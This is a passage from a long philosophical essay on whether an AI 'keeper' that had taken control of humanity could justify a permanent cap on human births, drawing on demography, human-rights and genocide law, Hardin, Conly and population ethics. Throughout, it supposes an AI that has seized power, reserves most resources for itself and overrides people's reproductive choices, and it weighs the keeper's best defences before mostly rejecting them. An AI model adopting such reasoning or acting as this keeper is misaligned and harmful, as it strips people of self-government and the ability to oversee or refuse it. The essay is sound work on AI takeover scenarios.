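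Sharing children among more adults could help a little. *The Psychological Impact of In Vitro Fertilization (IVF)*, a review of earlier studies, reports that years after treatment, people with adopted or biological children were better adjusted than those who remained childless. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from raising a child, biological or not. If an AI allowed one child for every two couples, all four adults could raise it together. With one child for every seven women, as in the first generation under a cap with very long lives, each adult would have only a small part in raising a shared child.

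### Growing up and growing old with few children

In a town with a constant population of 10,000, there would be one person under 18 for every three or four adults if people lived for 80 years on average, but only one for every 55 adults if they lived for 1,000. With the 1,000-year lifespan, ten children would be born there each year, enough for one small class. A village of 1,000 would have one birth a year, so a child would have no classmate of the same age.

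An AI could teach every child individually, so a shortage of pupils need not harm their education. Other children would be harder to replace. In *The Lore and Language of Schoolchildren* (1959), Iona and Peter Opie showed that children learn many of their games, rhymes and jokes from slightly older children, without adults. A village with one child of each age might lose those traditions. Families could solve this by moving closer together while their children were young. Even with 8 million births a year, the world would have about 144 million people under 18, enough to fill many large towns.

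Most adults would spend little of their lives around young relatives. Someone who raised two children and helped with four grandchildren, one after another, would have a child under 18 in the family for at most 108 years out of 1,000. Great-grandchildren and later generations would add to this, but they would share those children with many other ancestors.

Caring for relatives would be a problem mainly if the AI didn't help. Alburez-Gutierrez and colleagues expect that in ageing societies, middle-aged people will have more living parents and grandparents but fewer siblings to help care for them. A Chinese newborn in 2095 will have about five living great-grandparents, three times as many as in 1950, but many of them may be too frail to help raise her. An AI that could nurse the old or stop ageing would take most of this work off families, but it might not replace the company of relatives.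 In *Global Demographic-Cultural Shifts and 'Kinlessness'*, Mair and Anderson (2024) expect the share of older people with neither a partner nor children to rise in nearly every region over the next 50 years, and a strict cap would raise it further.

Inheritance would change in opposite ways depending on why there were few children. If couples had one child each and died at the usual ages, property would become concentrated, because each child would inherit from two parents. After five generations, one heir would own what 32 ancestors had owned. If people lived for 1,000 years, hardly anyone would inherit anything for centuries. Young people would depend on gifts or on the keeper, and older people could keep the best houses and the most respected positions almost indefinitely.

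Waiting for permission would also affect marriages. If one person in a thousand died each year and couples waited 500 years for a child, about 61% of people would live that long, but both partners would still be alive in only 37% of couples. Many of the surviving couples would have separated. *Self-Giving and Reflections on Life Extension*, a philosophical paper that defends choosing a natural lifespan, includes an imagined scene in which a 225-year-old tells a partner of 190 years that death now seems better than their life together. If a keeper gave permission to couples, it would have to decide what happened to the permission when a couple broke up.

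### Choosing between a long life and children

Philosophers debated whether people should give up children for longer lives well before anyone discussed AI keepers. In 1991 the utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer imagined a pill that would double the average lifespan from 75 to 150 years. Russell Blackford, who criticises Singer's argument in an article for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET, 2009), explains that the second 75 years would be slightly less happy than the first, and that limited resources would mean only half as many people could be born.

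Reason's *Radical Life Extension and the Problem of Malthusian Hells* works through the sums. Suppose happiness is 5 out of 10 for the first 75 years and 4 for the rest, an average of 4.5. Over the same period, the world can have either 2 billion short lives or 1 billion long ones:

2 billion × 75 years × 5 = 750 billion

1 billion × 150 years × 4.5 = 675 billion

Singer concluded that it would be better not to develop the life-extending pill, even though each person who took it would have a better life than someone with a normal lifespan. Blackford replied that a benevolent person would want whatever lives there were to go well, and wouldn't try to produce the largest total.

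Singer's result depends on the second half of life being less happy. If an AI could keep people as happy at 140 as at 40, both totals would be 750 billion, and his calculation would give no reason to prefer either world. In a later newspaper column, Singer (2012) gave a reason to favour longer lives, writing that people who are born know what they lose by dying, while those who never exist can't know what they are missing.

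Members of the public may accept a smaller population in exchange for longer lives, up to a point. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics* (Savulescu, 2025) reports an unpublished survey of 198 British people. In the survey, 69% chose a population of 2 million people living for 100 years over one of 64 million living for 75. But 64% chose 8 million people living for 150 years over 2 million living for 200. The questions were about imaginary worlds and did not ask people whether they would give up having a child themselves.

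Singer's argument concerns people who would never be born, and it needn't leave any couple childless. Once the population had settled at its new size, each woman could still have about two children over her longer life. John Davis, a philosopher who supports life extension, addressed the effect on would-be parents in *New Methuselahs* (2018). He proposed a policy called Forced Choice, under which people could either extend their lives and accept a limit on how many children they had, or live a normal lifespan with no limit on children.

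In ORBITER's *The Ethical Conundrum of Life Extension*, Davis argues that the limit would have to be severe. He and the demographer Shahin Davoudpour calculated that if people lived 150 years on average, births would have to fall to half a child per woman to keep the population from growing by more than a third. Half of all women could then have one child each, so nobody born under the rule would have siblings. From the second generation on, nobody would have aunts, uncles or cousins either.

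Some of Davis's figures look too high. He says a billion people who lived for 150 years and had 1.5 children per woman would triple in number and then stay at 3 billion indefinitely. But at 1.5 children per woman, each generation is smaller than the last, so the population would eventually fall. *Life Extension and Overpopulation* (Davis 2023) gives a revised calculation, in which average lives of 120 years would not add many people at the birth rates of rich countries. Lives of 1,000 years could still cause severe overpopulation, even at very low birth rates.

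Davis defends Forced Choice with John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which allows a government to restrict people's freedom to prevent harm to others. He argues that overpopulation would harm people who couldn't afford life extension or didn't want it, and that anyone who takes the treatment has accepted the limit. An objector might say that the choice itself harms people who want both long lives and children. Davis replies that if every frustrated wish counted as a harm, governments could not ban drunk driving. He adds that a right to life may cover only a normal lifespan.

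Davis's argument from consent works only if people can refuse the treatment and have as many children as they like. A keeper that stopped everyone from ageing without asking, or limited births for people with normal lifespans too, would not offer that choice. The option to refuse might also be worth less than it seems, because Davis describes refusing life extension as a kind of suicide, though not necessarily an immoral one. If he is right, his policy would ask people who wanted large families to accept something like an early death. Nicholas Agar rejects the comparison with suicide in a review of *New Methuselahs*, arguing that people can reasonably prefer a normal human life, partly because they value the relationships that come with it, just as a climber can reasonably risk death on Everest.

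In an earlier paper that Reason describes, Davis reached the opposite conclusion about which policy people's preferences favoured. He guessed that out of 100 people, 31 would want both children and long lives, 19 would take the treatment and have no children, and 50 would have children and live a normal lifespan. He then weighted each group's preferences by how long its members would live, using 500 years for people who took the treatment and 100 for everyone else. Letting people have both won by 15,500 years to 14,500. Moving one person from the first group to the second would have made the totals equal, so the result is weak evidence of what people would want.

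Forced Choice would also divide families. One sister might have three children and die at 80, while the other lived for centuries and watched her nieces and nephews grow old, unless they too chose long lives. A couple who disagreed would have to separate or accept that one would far outlive the other. Davis also answers the objection that society would probably fail to enforce the limits, but a keeper powerful enough to control fertility directly would have little difficulty enforcing them.

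### If people stopped wanting children

An AI could remove people's wish for children through upbringing, drugs or genetic changes, so that it never had to refuse anyone permission to have them. Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* (1932) describes such a society. Its rulers keep the population at about two billion and grow every child in a bottle. Its citizens find the word "mother" obscene and don't miss having families.

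Philosophers call a preference adaptive when it has shifted to fit what a person can get. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its name from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. The fox changes his mind without noticing. Elster distinguishes this from deliberately training oneself to want less, which he considers compatible with freedom. One sign of an adaptive preference is that it reverses when the circumstances do, so the fox wants the grapes again once he can reach them.

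By Elster's test, China's low birth rates after the government relaxed its limits don't look like a simple case of sour grapes, because few couples went back to wanting large families. Modern life might have led them to want one child, or the limits might have changed them permanently. The test would not detect a permanent change, and drugs or genetic engineering could produce one in everyone.

Sen gave a reason not to rely on people's own reports of how they are doing. In a 1944 survey near Calcutta, 48.5% of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5% of widows, although widows were generally more deprived. Sen thought people who expect little may stop noticing, or at least mentioning, what they lack. People who had lived under a cap for generations might likewise tell an AI they were content.

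Other philosophers object that a preference isn't bad just because circumstances shaped it, since circumstances shape all preferences. Donald Bruckner argued in 2009 that people have good reason to act on an adaptive preference if they would endorse it on reflection. Serene Khader (2011) asks whether the preference is compatible with a person's basic flourishing, and whether the person would probably give it up under better conditions. People who choose to have no children can clearly flourish, so not wanting children would not be bad in itself under Khader's approach.

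Removing the wish for children from people who already have it would destroy something they care about. Most of them would presumably refuse the treatment, much as parents would refuse a drug that made them indifferent to their children. Treating them anyway would end their frustration but wrong them in another way, and might count as killing them under Greenblatt's definition if it changed them enough.

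It is harder to say what people would lose if they were born without the wish for children. They would not feel deprived, and they might be as satisfied as people who choose to be childless today. But those people can change their minds, and they live among others who chose differently. Martha Nussbaum's list of the capabilities that every person should have includes choice in matters of reproduction, whether or not the person ever has children. An AI that removed both the wish and the option would leave people without that choice, even if nobody complained.

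Even if the AI removed people's wish for more children, a child with no siblings or cousins would still go without those relationships. If people no longer wanted any children and the AI produced them in nurseries to keep the population constant, those children might also grow up without parents.

The AI could try to settle the matter by temporarily restoring people's wish for children and their freedom to have them, then asking which condition they preferred. But anyone whose wish had returned would probably want to keep it and have a child. People who had never had the wish might refuse the experiment, just as most people today would refuse a drug that gave them a strong new desire they were unlikely to satisfy.

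## Could a permanent cap on births be justified?

A rule that hurts people can still be right if it prevents something worse. Most people accept quarantine during a deadly epidemic, for example, even though it separates families. Some biologists and philosophers have defended birth limits on similar grounds. International law, by contrast, starts from the right of parents to decide how many children they have.

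### The right to decide

In 1968, representatives of 84 countries met in Tehran to review twenty years of work on human rights. The declaration they adopted, printed in the United Nations' *Final Act of the International Conference on Human Rights* (1968), says that parents have a basic right to decide "freely and responsibly" how many children to have and how far apart. According to UNFPA's *International Conference on Human Rights*, this was the first global agreement on a right to choose the size of one's family.

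Some of the support for this right came from people who wanted fewer births. Geschichte-Menschenrechte's *UN Resolution on Human Rights Aspects of Family Planning (1968)* describes how John D. Rockefeller III persuaded 30 heads of state to sign a statement on population in 1967. In it, they called unplanned population growth a threat to the world and the opportunity to decide the number of one's children a basic human right. The signatories expected free choice and slower growth to go together. The two conflict only when people choose to have more children than a ruler wants.

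Unlike the Tehran declaration, the Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Discrimination Against Women (CEDAW), which the UN adopted in 1979, is a treaty. Its Article 16(1)(e) gives women and men "the same rights" to decide the number and spacing of their children. Read literally, this guarantees equality between the sexes, so a limit that bound both equally might not breach it. The committee that monitors the treaty reads the article more broadly, and wrote in 1994 that neither a partner nor a government may limit a woman's decision. China ratified the treaty in November 1980, less than two months after announcing the one-child policy nationally.

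At a UN conference in Cairo in 1994, 179 governments adopted a Programme of Action containing the fullest statement of the right. The Center for Reproductive Rights (2020) quotes its central passage, which gives the right to "all couples and individuals", not just parents, and covers the timing of children as well as their number and spacing. The rest of the passage, reproduced on Wikigender, says people should be able to make these decisions without discrimination, coercion or violence, and should consider the needs of their children and "their responsibilities towards the community".

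A ruler could cite those responsibilities, or the word "responsibly" in the earlier texts, to justify a cap. But *The human right to family planning* concludes that compulsion has no part in any of these agreements, and in 1990 the UN Human Rights Committee said that family planning policies should not be compulsory. Lawyers accept limits on many rights when a limit serves an important purpose and nothing milder would work. Anyone defending a compulsory cap would have to show at least that it meets both conditions.

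An AI that had taken power would not be a party to any treaty, and no court could make it obey one. The agreements are still evidence of what governments with very different religions and politics thought a ruler should not do.

### Would it be genocide?

Preventing births can amount to genocide under Article II(d) of the Genocide Convention (1948), which covers "imposing measures intended to prevent births within the group". As Opinio Juris' *Sexual and Reproductive Violence as Genocide in The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026) explains, a court must also find a specific intent to destroy all or part of a national, ethnic, racial or religious group. Courts have interpreted "destroy" to mean physical or biological destruction, according to The Standard's *The Gambia versus Myanmar and the nature of genocidal intent to destroy*, so an attempt to wipe out a group's language or religion doesn't qualify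 on its own.

The Uyghur Tribunal's *Judgment* (2021) is the most direct application of Article II(d). The tribunal, a panel of nine volunteers in London chaired by the barrister Geoffrey Nice, had no legal power. The World Uyghur Congress had asked Nice to set it up and supplied part of its early funding. The panel considered all five acts and found no evidence of organised mass killing. It found widespread torture, but could not conclude that China's government meant to destroy the Uyghurs by that means. It did find that the government was trying to shrink the Uyghur population through sterilisation, forced abortion and IUDs that women could not get removed.

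The panel then had to explain which part of the group the government intended to destroy, since it was not systematically killing anyone. The panel identified that part as the Uyghurs who would otherwise have been born. It accepted Adrian Zenz's estimate that by 2040 there would be between 2.6 and 4.6 million fewer Uyghurs than without the measures, a reduction of 20% to 34%, and held that they were a substantial part of the group. Its members wrote that they would have preferred not to find genocide, because the public associates the word with killing and because the finding might seem to come close to covering lawful population policy elsewhere. China's foreign ministry called the hearings "a political farce" (The Journal, 2021).

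The tribunal's reasoning is open to challenge because a group that ends up smaller than it might have been has not obviously been destroyed in part. By that standard, the one-child policy destroyed part of the Han Chinese majority, yet nobody accuses China's leaders of trying to destroy the Han. Most of the tribunal's case therefore depends on intent, which it inferred from policies that singled out Uyghurs, official complaints that minority populations were growing excessively, and a speech calling on officials to "break their lineage".

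In November 2026 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN court that settles disputes between states, ruled by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide against the Rohingya, a mainly Muslim minority. Human Rights Watch's *World Court Finds Myanmar Committed Rohingya Genocide* (2026) reports that the judges counted measures to prevent births among the genocidal acts, and that genocidal intent was "the only reasonable inference" from the evidence. They found that soldiers had used sexual violence to damage the Rohingya's will and ability to reproduce, according to Davar's *בית הדין הבינלאומי לצדק בהאג* (2026). But WGCU's *The U.N.'s top court rules Myanmar committed genocide against the Rohingya* (2026) notes that the court estimated about 10,000 Rohingya had been killed, so the ruling leaves open how the court would treat a ruler who prevented births and killed nobody.

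A keeper that sterilised everyone to make them the last generation would certainly be preventing births, and it would intend to end humanity biologically. But the Genocide Convention protects national, ethnic, racial and religious groups "and no others", as legal advisers told the Uyghur Tribunal, and humanity is none of these. Every such group would die out along with humanity, but the law requires the perpetrator to target people because they belong to a particular group, and the keeper would target them for being human. A prosecutor might answer that anyone who sets out to end humanity must also intend to end every people within it, whatever the motive, but no court has had to decide this.

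Some scholars want new laws to fill this gap. *International Criminal Law and the Future of Humanity* proposes a crime of omnicide, the intentional destruction of humanity, and argues that it differs from both genocide and crimes against humanity. *Endangering Humanity* proposes a crime of "postericide", intentional or reckless systematic conduct that is fit to bring about the near-extinction of humanity. Deliberately making one generation the last would fit both definitions. Preventing births until only 10,000 people remained would not be omnicide, because humanity would survive, but it might be postericide.

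A cap at today's population is much further from either crime. The UN's central projection is that the population would reach 10.3 billion in the 2080s without a cap, so holding it at 8.2 billion would leave it 20% smaller. That loss matches the low end of Zenz's estimate for the Uyghurs. A cap could qualify as genocide on the tribunal's arithmetic alone, but a keeper that applied it evenly and wanted humanity to continue would lack the intent to destroy anyone.

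A low enough cap cannot be applied evenly. If a keeper divided 10,000 places equally among the world's 7,000 languages, each would have fewer than two speakers. Including fewer languages would mean choosing which peoples continued, and choosing by ethnicity or religion would come close to what Article II(d) of the Genocide Convention describes.

Enforced sterilisation is a crime against humanity when it is part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians, whether or not the victims belong to a protected group. The International Criminal Court's definition excludes birth control that has "a non-permanent effect in practice". A keeper that made everyone infertile by default might claim this exception, since it could reverse the treatment at any time. But the effect would be permanent for people who died while waiting for permission to have children.

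### Hardin on the commons

Hardin published *The Tragedy of the Commons* in December 1968, seven months after the Tehran conference. He wrote that people must openly deny that a family alone has the right to decide its size.

He began with a pasture open to anyone. Suppose 100 herders use it. An extra animal is worth 1 unit to its owner, but the overgrazing it causes does 5 units of damage, spread evenly, so each herder bears 0.05. The owner gains 0.95 by adding the animal, although the group loses 4. Every herder has the same reason to add one, and if all do, each gains 1 and loses 5.

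Hardin thought that children in a welfare state were like the extra animals herders add to a shared pasture. He rejected appeals to conscience, because people who responded would have fewer children and their descendants would gradually be outnumbered by those of people who didn't. He concluded that the only remedy was "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon by the majority of the people affected".

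The political scientist Elinor Ostrom showed that people can share a pasture without ruining it or being ruled from outside. In *Governing the Commons* (1990) she described Törbel, a Swiss village whose residents agreed in 1517 that nobody could send more cows to the shared alpine pasture than they could feed through the winter. They enforced the rule themselves, and it was still working in the twentieth century. Hardin later accepted that his argument applied to an unmanaged commons.

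Ostrom's reply weakens the case for a limit that an outsider designs and imposes, but it does not refute the case for limits in general, since Törbel had one. Hardin's own formula also required that coercion be mutual and that those affected agree to it.

### Conly on one child

The philosopher Sarah Conly made the fullest modern argument for limits on births in *One Child* (2016). She argues that if the right to have children protects the chance to have a family, which many people need for a decent life, then one child is enough to satisfy it. Parents may badly want a second or third child, but in her view wanting something doesn't create a right to it.

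Conly then argues that nobody has a right to do things that together cause grave harm, even if each person's contribution is tiny. One family's sewage may not noticeably pollute a river, but a town can still forbid everyone to dump sewage in it. In the same way, if growing numbers of people were wrecking the conditions others depend on, a government could limit each couple to one child until the population was sustainable. She rules out forced abortion and forced sterilisation, and favours penalties such as fines.

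If the world can bear more people, a second child harms nobody and she has no reason for a limit. Her limit of one child per couple also could not be permanent, because it would end in extinction.

Critics of birth limits doubt that the coercion can stay as mild as Conly wants. Some couples will have the child despite a fine, and the government must then accept those births or use harsher means, as China did. A keeper could avoid that choice by making everyone infertile in advance, but it would then be interfering with the bodies of people who would never have exceeded the limit. For someone who thinks consent to medical treatment matters in itself, that is a greater wrong overall, though a smaller one to each person.

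Limits also burden some people more than others. Women go through pregnancy and, in practice, most of the sterilisations and contraceptive procedures. Fines hardly restrict the rich. A limit of one or two children makes little difference to a couple who wanted one, but it severely restricts a community whose religion prizes large families. A keeper could remove some of these inequalities by making contraception painless and refusing to sell exemptions, but people would still want different numbers of children.

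Population size is also only one cause of the harm Conly wants to prevent. Consumption matters as much, and the first child of a rich family may use more than all the children of a poor one. A government could tax pollution or ration energy without limiting births.

Even where numbers do matter, milder methods may be enough. In *Population Engineering and the Fight against Climate Change* (2016), Colin Hickey, Travis Rieder and Jake Earl rank policies by how much they interfere with choice, from better education and access to contraception, through persuasion and financial incentives, to coercion. They defend everything short of coercion. Conly could answer that persuasion is too slow in an emergency, but birth limits are slow as well. Corey Bradshaw and Barry Brook calculated in 2014 that even a worldwide one-child policy would leave between 5 and 10 billion people in 2100. So a problem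 that gets worse within decades needs other remedies, and there is time to try milder methods first on one that builds up over centuries.

### Do the arguments work for a keeper?

Hardin and Conly both assume that resources are scarce. An AI keeping humans would not face that scarcity, at least for a long time. Today's population would use 2 parts in 10 trillion of the Sun's output, so people would run short only because the AI had reserved the rest. That shortage would not justify a cap on births, just as someone who seized every well in a valley could not use the lack of water to justify fining families for having too many children.

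A keeper might object that it has good uses for the rest, such as powering trillions of happy digital minds with the other stars. Energy spent on more humans would then mean fewer of those minds, so the scarcity would matter morally. This is a keeper's best defence, but it could only justify a cap far above today's numbers. Doubling the human population would take another 2 parts in 10 trillion of one star's output. Even if the digital minds and the humans had equal claims, the keeper would still have to justify giving the digital minds nearly everything. The defence also fails for an AI that spends the resources on something of no value to anybody.

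The arguments also assume a rule-maker who answers to the people it rules. Hardin wanted majority agreement, and Conly writes about governments that citizens can replace. Majority agreement can still be unjust, since a majority might vote to limit only a minority's births, but people under a keeper would lack even the protection of needing a majority to agree. A keeper could hold a vote on its cap, but the vote would mean something only if it were free of threats and the keeper would accept a refusal, and people could not easily check either condition.

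Some rules imposed after a takeover could still be justified. The law of war requires even an army that occupies foreign territory illegally to keep public order there, and residents have good reason to obey its traffic laws because they would need similar ones if the army left. This suggests testing a keeper's cap by asking whether people would still need the limit if the keeper disappeared. A cap at today's population fails this test, because people free to use the rest of the solar system would not need a cap for thousands of years.

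If the population grew steadily, people who stayed on Earth would need some limit within a few centuries, and self-governing people with a fixed allotment would eventually need one too. A defender of the cap can therefore argue that the keeper only imposes early a limit that people would later have to set for themselves.

The reply is right that growth must stop, but it doesn't follow that the keeper should choose when, or at what number. With the same energy, people could choose to be many and live modestly or to be few and live lavishly, and physics gives no reason to prefer either. One generation might want large families and accept less for each person, and the next might prefer the reverse. A permanent cap at one number would make these choices for everyone who will ever live, including people whose circumstances nobody can foresee.

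The arguments for limits also assume that the limits will end when the emergency does. A keeper could partly meet this condition by letting its cap expire every 30 years unless the people under it voted to renew it, or by raising the cap as its own territory grew. The more such conditions it accepted, the more its cap would resemble an allotment that people govern themselves.

Accepting a cap on births might still be wise if humans could bargain with an AI before a takeover and it offered to spare everyone in return. But their agreement wouldn't give the AI a right to impose the cap, since the AI would have created the danger that made the offer attractive. Similarly, a kidnapper's victim may reasonably agree to stay in one room, but that doesn't give the kidnapper a right to lock the door.

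### Limits on copying digital minds

Humans may one day want to impose birth limits of their own on digital minds, which are conscious or otherwise morally important beings that run on computers. Carl Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom discuss such minds in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021). Like uploads, digital minds could multiply far faster than people by copying themselves. If one mind copied itself every day and every copy did the same, there would be more than 8 billion copies after 33 days, given enough computers to run them.

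That speed would strain arrangements that depend on slow human reproduction. A state that guarantees every person an income could not guarantee one to every copy. In a democracy, a candidate who could copy willing supporters could create a majority. Workers who could copy themselves whenever it was profitable would drive wages down towards the price of the electricity they ran on, which might be too little for a human to live on. Bostrom and Shulman think that societies with digital minds may therefore need to limit their reproduction.

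Bostrom had made a related point with Yudkowsky in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2014), suggesting that reproductive freedom for humans rests on deeper principles combined with facts about how humans reproduce. If those facts differ, the same principles may support a different rule, even for beings whose interests count as much as ours.

Anyone who accepts this argument must explain why a keeper couldn't apply it to humans. One answer is that humans multiply slowly. Their numbers have never grown by much more than 2% a year, which leaves decades to notice a problem and try something milder than a ban. But even at 1% growth, humans would need the Sun's whole energy output in about 2,900 years. To an AI planning for billions of years, that might look as sudden as a month of daily copying looks to us. Slow growth is still a reason not to impose a cap now, because a patient AI could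 easily wait a few centuries to see whether one was needed.

Limits on copying digital minds and limits on human births also affect individuals differently. A government could restrict copying by controlling access to large computers, without altering any existing mind, whereas a keeper limiting births would have to interfere with people's bodies or separate couples. This difference would shrink if digital minds depended on those computers as people depend on their bodies.

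Humans and digital minds may also have different interests in reproducing. People want children so they can raise someone new, over many years, into a person unlike themselves, whereas a copy starts out fully grown, with its original's memories and opinions. Some digital minds might not want to copy themselves, so a limit on copying wouldn't frustrate them. Others, particularly uploads of human beings, might want to create and raise a digital child as much as any couple wants a baby. A defender of human reproductive freedom would have to allow them some births but could still restrict instant copying.

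These differences justify stricter limits on copying than on human births, but humans would still have to meet the conditions that a keeper fails to meet. If digital minds had interests that mattered, and humans permanently capped their numbers without giving them a say, we would be treating them much as a keeper would treat us. People who doubt that any digital mind has interests can avoid this conclusion only while that doubt is reasonable.

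One rule could apply to both humans and digital minds. Anyone who created a new mind would have to provide for it out of their own share of resources, and would gain no extra political power from it until it was independent. Couples with an ordinary share could then have children, and digital minds could have descendants, but nobody could take resources or political power from others by multiplying. The rule would be unfair if a keeper owned nearly everything, because it could make almost as many copies of itself as it liked, while the people it had left with almost nothing could provide for few children. Applying the rule fairly would first require examining how the keeper got its share.

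## What would humanity lose if its numbers were fixed for ever?

A permanent cap would limit how many people ever live, though even a very low one could allow a great many. A population of ten thousand people who live to 80 has 125 births a year, or 125 billion in a billion years. Demographers estimate that about 117 billion humans have lived so far, so a captive population the size of a small town could more than double the number of people who have ever existed in that time.

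| Population at any time | Lives of 80 years in a billion years |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 125 billion, or about 10¹¹ |
| 8 billion | 10¹⁷ |
| 10²³ | about 10³⁰ |

The last population comes from Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003), which assumed that an average star could support 10 billion biological humans and that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has about 10 trillion stars. On those figures, each second of delay in settling them loses the potential for 100 trillion lives, or about 10²⁹ if people lived as software. Bostrom used "astronomical waste" to mean the loss from delay. The EA Forum's *Astronomical waste* explains that later writers usually mean the loss from an expansion that fails or goes wrong, and a cap would be astronomical waste in that sense.

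A population of 8 billion is about 12 trillion times smaller than the 10²³ people Bostrom estimated. But if the AI kept the other stars for itself, the takeover rather than the cap would cause most of this loss. If it left people only the Earth, and the Earth could support 10 billion of them indefinitely, a cap at 8 billion would prevent a fifth of the possible lives. If it also left them the Sun, which could power about 4 × 10²² people at 10 kilowatts each, the same cap would prevent nearly all of them.

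The length and quality of lives matter as well as their number. If people lived for 1,000 years instead of 80, a population fixed at 8 billion would have 12.5 times fewer lives over a billion years, but the same total years of life. Those lives could also become richer. Nesov argues in *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* that a small share of matter limits how far individual minds can grow, because a mind can only do so much computation with the matter around one star. An AI that capped numbers but not resources would remove that limit. With 4 billion reachable galaxies, each of 8 billion people could have half a galaxy. Nobody knows whether such a person's life could be trillions of times better than ours, as it would need to be to make up for the missing lives.

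### Contented people and existential catastrophe

Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that threatens the premature extinction of intelligent life that originated on Earth or "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Neither definition depends on whether the people alive at the time are happy. In an interview with Andy Fitch, Ord gave the example of a ruined environment that reduced people to foraging for ever. The foragers might be content, but humanity would have lost nearly all of its potential.

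According to *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), published by the research group Forethought, it would be an existential catastrophe if a misaligned AI took control, created a future of almost no value and conserved humans "as we have done with giant pandas".

According to EA Forum's *Dystopia*, Ord divides permanent dystopias into those that none of their inhabitants want, those that only some want and those that most want. A contented population under a cap would fall into the last group, if it is a dystopia at all. Ord describes civilisations locked into a terrible form as having "little or no value". By ordinary standards, eight billion happy people have more value than that. They fit the description only if one compares them with the 10²³ who might have lived instead, and whether to make that comparison depends on one's moral theory.

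The philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, discusses a case closer to a cap, in which extreme climate change permanently reduces the number of people the Earth can support but does not bring extinction any nearer. She includes it among the outcomes that a good definition of existential catastrophe should cover.

Greaves also shows that "potential" is hard to define. If it means the best future that is still possible, almost nothing destroys it, because a tiny chance of recovery almost always remains. She imagines a global dictatorship with a 1% chance of being overthrown, and argues that this should still count as a catastrophe. She therefore prefers to measure the loss in expected value, which weights the value of each possible future by its probability.

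Suppose a keeper holds the population at 8 billion, but there is a 1% chance that people eventually go free and settle Bostrom's supercluster. Over a billion years, the settled supercluster would hold 10³⁰ lives, so a 1% chance of settling it adds 10²⁸ expected lives, 100 billion times the number under the cap. Someone who simply adds up expected lives should therefore prefer a cap of 10,000 with a 2% chance of release to a cap of 8 billion with a 1% chance.

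Greaves also argues that it need not be a catastrophe if Homo sapiens disappears and is replaced by beings with similar intelligence and capacity for wellbeing. Even an AI without feelings might not cause a catastrophe if it created many flourishing minds. By this standard, a cap on humans would be an existential catastrophe only if the keeper did nothing comparably valuable with the rest of the universe.

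### How the verdict changes with the theory

Population ethics is the branch of moral philosophy that compares outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. On the total view, the best outcome is the one with the most wellbeing summed over everyone who ever lives. On this view, every good life that a cap prevents is a loss, as serious as removing all the good from an equally good life.

The main objection to the total view is what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. Suppose 8 billion people have lives worth 9 points each, for a total of 72 billion. A trillion people with lives worth 0.1 points each, barely worth living, have a total of 100 billion, so the total view ranks their world higher. Someone who condemns a cap because of the lives it prevents may have to prefer this crowded world to a smaller, happier one.

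On the average view, only wellbeing per person matters, so a cap loses nothing if people are as happy under it as they would be without it. A keeper with 10,000 blissful humans would do better than one with 10 billion slightly less happy ones. But the view also implies that adding happy people is bad if they are even slightly less happy than everyone else. Adding a million people with a wellbeing of 9 to a million with a wellbeing of 10 lowers the average to 9.5. Adding one person in agony, at −100, barely changes the average, so it is the better choice on this view.

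If the average includes everyone who has ever lived, a very low cap is a loss. Many people in the past died as children, so suppose past lives were worth 3 points on average and lives in the AI's care are worth 9. After a billion years with 10,000 people, the average over all of history would be about 6.1. With 8 billion people it would be almost exactly 9, because future lives would vastly outnumber past ones.

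On person-affecting views, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for particular people. Someone who never exists has no life that could have gone better, so on these views a cap does not wrong the people it prevents from being born. It can still wrong living people, for example by stopping them from having a child.

It is harder to say what people born later under the cap would lose. A rule on births changes who has children and when, so after a few generations nobody alive would have existed without it. A girl born under the cap in 2500 therefore could not say that she would have been better off without it. Parfit called this the non-identity problem. She could still object to what the AI did to her during her lifetime, such as sterilising her, but not to the population being small when she was born.

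Person-affecting views imply that ending humanity would not be wrong if every living person were happy to be the last generation, which many people find unacceptable. Many also reject the implication that people could not complain if a keeper bred them to have unpleasant lives that were still worth living, since they would not otherwise exist. To avoid saying the same about lives of pure misery, defenders usually add that it is bad to create a miserable person but not good to create a happy one. Many people share this intuition, but philosophers have struggled to explain why the two cases should differ.

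In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, Nesov describes an AI that lets everyone now alive die and later restarts humanity from genetic data and records of its culture. On person-affecting views, this would be the murder of eight billion people with no compensating benefit. On the total view, almost nothing would be lost if the new humanity was as large and happy as the old one would have been. If the AI instead treated a last generation well until it died out, the loss would be great on the total view and almost nothing on person-affecting views.

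Some theories fall between these views. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, one candidate measure is total wellbeing with an upper limit on its value, so that each extra life adds less as the total grows. Writing W for the wellbeing of everyone who ever lives, one such rule is

V = tanh(W/S)

where tanh is a function that climbs towards 1 without reaching it, and S determines how much wellbeing it takes to get close. If S equals the wellbeing of 10¹⁷ good lives, then 8 billion people for a billion years would achieve 76% of the greatest possible value, and 10,000 people would achieve about two millionths. If S equals 100 billion lives, 10,000 people would achieve 98%. But the 117 billion people of the past, if their lives had been equally good, would already have achieved 82%. A limit low enough to make a tiny population acceptable therefore also makes it fairly unimportant whether humanity has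 a future.

The same article describes a "Common-sense utopia" of 100 billion very happy people. According to the article, common-sense intuition says that no future could be good enough to justify trading a guarantee of this utopia for a 0.1% chance of something better and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. The example suggests that a fixed population could still have much of the value of the best possible future. But people in this utopia are free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others, and to live beyond the Earth if they choose. A keeper could keep as many people just as happy without giving them that freedom.

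Greaves notes that human extinction may not be bad at all on theories that give much more weight to suffering than to happiness. Some people welcome extinction because of the harm humans do to animals. On views like these, a low cap could even be an improvement. By contrast, a person might care about human achievement or the survival of a tradition rather than anyone's wellbeing.

### Scheffler on people who come after us

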